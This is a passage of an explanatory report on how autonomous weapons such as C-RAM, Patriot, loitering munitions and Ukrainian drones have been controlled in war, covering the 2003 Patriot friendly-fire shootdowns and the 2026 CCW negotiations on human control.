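Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to field more of these weapons quickly. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that it plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to help the armed forces and industry "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned weapons and other systems. If it succeeds, the test office will have more weapons and software versions to examine, possibly with a third of its former budget.

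## How have autonomous weapons been controlled in actual wars?

Armed forces have so far kept most autonomous weapons within fairly tight limits, according to the ICRC. They mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under live supervision, and many of the weapons stay in one place. In 2021 the ICRC told states that its proposed rules were in line with this practice, but it now warns that the practice is changing.

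### Defending bases, ships and vehicles

C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) protects military bases. The United States developed it after its forces in Iraq identified the need in 2004. It uses a land version of the rapid-fire gun that defends US warships against missiles. Once a commander has activated C-RAM, it can detect, track, select and shoot at an incoming mortar bomb by itself.

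The C-RAM gun's computer is programmed to set the zones in which the gun may fire, using constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Rounds that miss destroy themselves, which reduces the danger to people nearby. The commander decides when to activate the system, watches it work and can switch it off at any time. According to the ICRC record of the 2016 Versoix meeting, when someone asked whether a person could realistically intervene at such speed, a speaker replied that C-RAM operates only for limited periods. The reply suggests that the commander has more control over when the gun is active than over what each burst hits.

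Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the meeting that the system had shot down missiles and mortar bombs in hundreds of attacks since 2005. Participants also heard that nobody had reported any harm to bystanders in 11 years. This information comes from the armed forces that operate the system, and an absence of reports is weaker evidence than an independent count. But the claim is plausible, because few civilian objects move like a mortar bomb.

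Israel's Iron Dome uses missiles to intercept rockets. Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer, put its success rate at about 90%, but said it had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. The 90% figure doesn't measure how often it selects the wrong target.

Trophy protects armoured vehicles and travels with them, so crews have less control over its surroundings. Its radar detects an incoming grenade or missile, and it fires a burst of small metal balls only if its computer calculates that the munition would hit the vehicle. Crews normally leave it on for a whole journey, and people may be standing near the road. By 2016, after five years of use, nobody had reported a civilian casualty.

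Armies were more cautious about weapons aimed at people. Sentry Tech, an automated gun post, can detect a person by itself, but a speaker at Versoix said a remote operator has to fire it. Another participant said the same about South Korea's sentry guns.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

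The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), programmers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. The criteria were therefore very broad, and an aircraft descending to land met them.

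Several safeguards then failed. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and it did not respond. The aircraft might have answered a simpler query, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had no wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

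US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew decided to fire on the Tornado, but they relied on the software's label. A narrower target profile might have saved the aircraft even if the crew had acted the same way.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes the safeguard that commanders added in response. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once. The interceptor's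 sensor searched for the missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

The officer had a working link and the authority to stop the attack, but did not know or did not remember what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley, who had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, thought the reprimand unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

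The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached a similar view of the whole system. It found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board noted that with so many flights, even very unlikely failures could be expected to occur. For example, if each of 60 batteries had observed every flight, they would have made 2.46 million observations (41,000 × 60). A program that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations would then have produced two or three false threats.

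Patriot fired at only 11 apparent threats, and two of them were friendly aircraft. Those two errors amount to about 0.005% of the flights, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate at 18% of engagements and called it unacceptable. The 18% figure is more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the next missile symbol on the screen.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Air Force went further during the war and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get that permission. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen training much. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and doubts that even well-trained people can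 supervise one reliably.

Attacks on an enemy are rarely documented as thoroughly as these shootdowns. British investigators had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and American officials published findings unflattering to their own forces.

### Weapons that search for a target

Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, resembles the radar-hunting weapon in the valley. It can circle an area for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar whose emissions it detects. Crews often switch their radars off to avoid attack, and the long flight lets the Harpy wait until they switch them on again. Its maker describes it as autonomous. Its main safeguard is the target profile. In an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that a child in the street will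 not be carrying a powerful radar, whereas software that recognises images might mistake the child for a soldier.

Navies have used similar limits under water. The MU90 torpedo finds a target submarine on its own after launch, but its programming keeps it below a certain depth, away from ships on the surface. In 2016 Heather Roff told the Versoix meeting that some newer loitering munitions still had a human in the loop, including the Hero 30, which is designed for use against people.

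The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon had attacked people came from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there. In March 2020, Turkish-backed forces of the Tripoli government began an offensive against troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel added that users had programmed these weapons to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

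The panel's passage does not identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 selected a person without approval, though headlines soon announced that killer robots had arrived. It groups the Kargu-2 with remotely piloted drones, so a reader cannot tell which weapon hit which target. Programming a weapon to work without a link to its operator also does not prove that anyone used it that way. The panel's text uses "significant casualties" to describe losses among Haftar's Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems, though some readers took the phrase to mean his soldiers.

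Turkey denied the claim. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the technology made autonomous attacks possible but a person always gave the final order. Demir was not a neutral source, because the panel had accused Turkey of breaking the embargo by supplying the weapon. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald, a war-studies lecturer in London, thought nobody could tell whether it had occurred. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from West Point's Lieber Institute, also treats autonomous use only as a possibility.

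The panel established that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, but not that it killed anyone autonomously. Eyewitnesses could not have determined whether it did because, as Kallenborn says, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is controlling it.

### Ukraine: finishing the attack after the link fails

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between pilot and drone, and small attack drones often lose their signal on the final approach. Armed forces have tried to solve this problem with software that completes the attack and with a cable that replaces the radio.

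The software usually works only after a person has chosen a target. The pilot flies the drone towards the front, sees a vehicle on the video feed and marks it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps the marked object in view and steers into it. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, cites a May 2026 report that Ukrainian drones use such software over the last several hundred metres of flight.

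A drone used this way is not autonomous in this report's sense, because a person selected the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A hypothetical drone flying at 25 metres per second would take 20 seconds to cover its last 500 metres. A soldier could surrender in that time, but far less is likely to change than during a two-hour search. Legally, the drone is close to an artillery shell, provided the software keeps it on the object the pilot marked.

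Targeting software does not always keep a drone on the target its operator chose. Bohdan, a Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tested such software, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on rough ground. If the software loses a lorry, the drone may miss or hit something beside the lorry that nobody chose.

Pilots have nevertheless come to depend on this guidance. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* relays a Reuters account from a pilot with the call sign Mex, who described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. Mex said the drone would never have reached it without the extra guidance. This is only one account, but it fits the wider trend. According to Trench Art, Ukraine began using such guidance on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and extended it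 to longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026.

A fibre-optic drone is literally tethered to its pilot. As it flies, it unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries the camera's picture to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone. Radio jamming cannot interrupt this connection, so the pilot can see the target almost until impact and can still turn the drone away. The drone can go only as far as its cable, which may also snag or break. Bohdan expected these drones to become more common within a year. Their use weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to use autonomous weapons, at least for targets within reach of the cable.

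### Has software chosen targets without approval?

Until 2025 most observers of the war in Ukraine thought that people still chose the targets. In June that year the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly describes software that recognises targets, tracks them or navigates, but typically does not find, select and attack targets on its own.

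People who build drones thought that the remaining step to autonomy was small. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, quoted under the name Walrus in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said that both sides already had the ability but did not use it widely, and expected more use within 18 months. Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), quotes someone marvelling that AI sees a target a kilometre away, which the user may not see at all, and marks it with a square. The square suggests that a person is still looking at a screen, but the software now points out the target to that person, a task the pilot used to do for the software.

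Ukraine is also developing drones that would intercept Russian attack drones automatically. The deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that such a system did not exist yet but that Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices" (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company develops drone autonomy, forecast that there could be thousands by the end of 2026. This would be one of the easier kinds of autonomy to justify legally, because an attack drone is a military objective by nature and carries no crew. The interceptors would still have to avoid other aircraft, and their users would have to consider where the wreckage might fall.

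Two more serious reports became public in 2026. In June a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed that ten drones had killed Russian soldiers without any human approval in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their own communications, searched with onboard software and attacked what they found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially maintains that it fields no such weapons.

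A developer has a commercial reason to make such a claim, and the journal's account includes neither the name of a military unit nor a death toll. The account also states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance software that Ukrainian pilots openly describe using. If the claim is true, the drones were attacking people, targets for which militaries had until then mostly used remote-controlled guns.

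The other report concerns a strike on a city, and it has physical evidence behind it. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone, apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and others. They believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), a Norwegian report that relays the *New York Times*. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found unencrypted, still readable object-recognition software in the wreckage.

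This is better evidence than there was for Libya or Chasiv Yar, because other experts could in principle inspect the software. But the evidence still comes from one side in the war. The software is also better evidence of what the drone could do than of what it did on that flight, when an operator may have had a link to it. The crash into a wall could have killed the same three people even if a pilot had been steering.

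The code may matter more as evidence about the people who programmed and used the weapon. A petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object, and a camera cannot show whether the enemy's use of it or plans for it have made it a military objective. If somebody set the software to attack petrol stations in a city, the violation began with that person's choice of target profile. A Small Wars Journal article raises the concern that weapons without a data link will leave investigators no operator logs or video. Readable software can partly replace that evidence, but an army that expects its drones to be captured could encrypt the software.

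### Looser limits on target, place and supervision

The ICRC says armed forces are integrating AI into targeting, developing swarms, and attacking more types of target in more situations, including with "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions. In 2021 it had already noted military interest in using autonomous weapons in cities and with less supervision. The reports from Ukraine are consistent with these trends, although there is still little evidence that software has selected people or buildings without approval.

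In older systems, a strong limit could make up for a weak one. Nobody can veto each burst from a C-RAM gun, but the gun fires only at objects that behave like incoming munitions, inside zones that exclude known aircraft. Patriot's target profile was too broad for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and its supervisors did not compensate for that. In Ukraine, jamming weakens supervision just as developers turn to targeting vehicles and soldiers, which are much harder to describe in a profile than a mortar bomb. Boulanin and colleagues' rule that one weak control requires stricter ones elsewhere would suggest narrower target profiles and emptier areas. A drone that selects its own target in Zaporizhzhia would break that rule by combining weak supervision with a broad target profile and a populated area.

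Better links between pilots and drones would remove only part of the pressure to make drones autonomous. Fibre-optic cable defeats jamming, but each drone still needs a pilot, so an army short of people has a reason to want weapons that can operate without one. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100".

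## What rules on human control are states negotiating?

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted "a set of elements of an instrument", which could become the basis of a treaty. The elements require control and human judgement, but they largely leave states to choose between programmed limits and a tether. In November the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave the group until 2028 to continue its work, but did not decide whether the result will be legally binding.

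### How the text took shape

The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a text. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The revised draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would also bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law.

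According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair revised the December draft by moving the phrase about human judgement and control from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This suited states that deny IHL already requires human control, but it also made the requirement look like a new obligation, which some of those states oppose.

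The chair removed the clause on making and transferring weapons in the final week. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but accepted the draft as a basis for further work. Switzerland called the draft the minimum and warned against any more deletions, but several followed within a day and a half.

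### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the group's report covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening. A few hours before the group adopted the report, the chair explained how to read this paragraph, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

The chair said that a system's capabilities matter, rather than the use its designers intended. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to be covered even when its crew approves each shot in semi-automatic mode, because it can also fire without approval.

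The chair also explained that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people responsible for the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, but not a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. This supports Sari's reading of the June draft, and means that a weapon sent to attack any radar in the valley counts as autonomous. The explanation is on the record of the meeting but is not in the paragraph.

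Sari thinks the paragraph still leaves important questions open. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he points out that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. That excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the target, each sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to include it in a weapon review. Sari doubts the negotiators clearly intended this.

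### Programmed limits, a tether, or either

The main source for what the group cut is *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) ("AI weapons with a lower bar for 'human control': a disaster?"), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) that compares the adopted report with the draft of June 2026. Together with the earlier drafts and the chair's statements, the article shows what happened to each provision on control.

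| Provision | What happened to it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Control and human judgement | Kept, in a new word order | Programmed limits, a tether or both |
| Limits on types of target, area and duration | In the December draft, and not among the reported deletions | Programmed limits |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Dropped in September | A programmed limit |
| Attacks only on military objectives by nature | Dropped between December and July | A programmed limit, through the target profile |
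| No material change to targets or mission without human action or approval | Reported as dropped in September | Software that cannot make the change, or a tether for asking permission |
| Use and expected effects that people can understand | Kept, after stricter wording fell | Testing and training |

The first provision caused one of the sharpest disputes. The June draft required "human judgement and control", but the adopted report refers to "control and human judgement", where "human" no longer clearly applies to control. States including Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep the June wording because the new wording could allow control by a machine.

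Pakistan had explained in 2025 that human judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive. It described human control as the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. 한겨레21 gives setting the weapon's area, duration and target characteristics as an example of control. A commander could set all of these before launch, so even the stronger wording would not have made a tether compulsory.

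Türkiye accepted the adopted wording on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. A state that reads the text this way could rely on programmed limits alone, much as Schuller proposed. The chair's summary of the adopted elements for diplomats preparing the Review Conference also mentioned no duty to be able to stop a weapon after activation. Article 57 may still make a link necessary for a particular attack.

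The provision on changes during a mission came closest to requiring a tether. Suppose the radar-hunting weapon finds no radars and its software identifies supply trucks as an alternative target. Under the June draft, a person would have had to approve the change, which would have required a communications link. Without a link, the weapon would have had to keep to radars or return to base. Only hours before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised. If this was the provision that 한겨레21 reports as deleted, negotiators must have cut or rewritten it that evening.

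Without the limit on engagements, a swarm could make the same mistake 40 times while staying within its permitted area and period.

### The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects

The June draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. This rule came closer than any other in the negotiations to Schuller's test of reasonable predictability, but it is not in the final text.

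Israel wanted to keep only the word "limit". It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require states to foresee a weapon's effects in order to use it lawfully, because unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States objected that the clause repeated another one, under which states may use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without complaint and fully reflected existing law.

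The American and Israeli objections are hard to reconcile. If the clause only repeated existing law, the law already requires users to anticipate a weapon's effects, which Israel denied. The proportionality rule does require some foresight, though Israel is right that IHL does not require perfect foresight. The clause required only as much as IHL does. Deleting it doesn't change the law, but it removes a sentence that the ICRC could have cited against an unpredictable weapon.

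In January 2026 Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the chair had deleted from the draft a call for weapons whose effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". A similar requirement was back by June, but gone again in September. Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions from robotics. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving a weapon's inputs and outputs so that investigators could reconstruct its behaviour.

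Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Pakistan had the stronger argument, because the standard in the draft was only adequate predictability. Testers would still need to know what error rate is adequate, and no draft specified one.

The adopted text has a weaker requirement, that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A good manual and a trained crew might meet that requirement, but they would not help an investigator find out later why a weapon had attacked a bus.

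### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts all the others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the final session, urged states to keep the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It also proposed adding a ban on any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. A second addition would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships.

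The first proposal takes its wording almost directly from the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them. It would not cover every weapon that kills people. A weapon that recognises tanks would remain lawful, even though its attacks can kill their crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

Besides the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC gives two reasons for this ban that do not depend on how the weapons perform in battle. Police and security forces might start using them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them, as they have other weapons.

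Objects of this kind seldom become civilian between a weapon's activation and its strike, which is the reason for the second proposal. That restriction would allow the radar-hunting weapon in the valley but forbid setting an autonomous drone to attack petrol stations.

Both additions restrict what a weapon may attack, so an army could comply mainly by limiting the target profile, without a tether. They are also easier to check than a general duty of human control, because an inspector who can read the profile can see whether it describes people.

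The proposed ban on targeting people could lead to more civilian deaths in some attacks. In Wood's example, a small armed drone would kill fewer civilians in a command centre than a guided bomb would. If the drone chose its own targets, the ban would rule it out and leave the attacker with the bomb, a remotely operated weapon or no attack. The ICRC's concerns about policing and proliferation may outweigh this drawback, but they are reasons to make a new rule and do not show that every such attack is already unlawful.

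### A new treaty or existing law

The states that want a treaty think IHL already covers autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held in September, Austria argues that states need legal clarity because otherwise each will develop its own interpretation, which would undermine the law. Others point to gaps in accountability, because IHL places duties on states and people, not on machines, as In den Bosch told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint.

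Russia told the same preparatory meeting that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. It considers human control important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia also expects these weapons to reduce war's harm to protected people. The United States likewise thinks existing law is enough and prefers voluntary norms. Its Directive 3000.09 sets detailed testing requirements, but other states cannot enforce it.

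Türkiye also opposes a binding instrument. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and said it does not want other states to treat the adopted text as evidence that the Protocol's rules bind Türkiye as customary law. The United Kingdom and China both welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that states could agree on within the CCW, but at the preparatory meeting neither called for a treaty or rejected one.

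Russia and the United States are right that the law already applies, and other states agree. But states disagree about when an attack begins, whether a "specific" target can be a class of objects, and whether a person must be able to intervene. Leaving the form of control to each state would preserve those disagreements, as Austria fears. A treaty would settle them only if it were worded more precisely than the September text, which Türkiye could join while stating for the record that it changed nothing.

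Suppliers might also try to set limits. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September.

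### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group asked the Review Conference to endorse its elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the elements enough to start negotiating a treaty, though they did not reflect all the progress the group had made. Austria warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing.

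Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports two proposals for a faster timetable. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW, and binds the states that accept it. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol.

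The conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, kept Schialer's two-year period but dropped the commitment to a protocol. According to JURIST, a legal news service, opposition from major military powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will instead draft "an international instrument" during 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

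Many states supported a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the conference. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, but its count fits earlier figures. By early September, more than 70 states had accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), up from the 42 that made a joint statement a year before.

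Because the talks require consensus, unless the United States and Russia change their positions, they can block a binding protocol in 2028, as they blocked the mandate in 2026, however many states support it. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions in 2008, and adopt stricter rules, including those dropped from the text in September. But neither the United States nor Russia has joined either of those treaties, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the states most likely to use such weapons.
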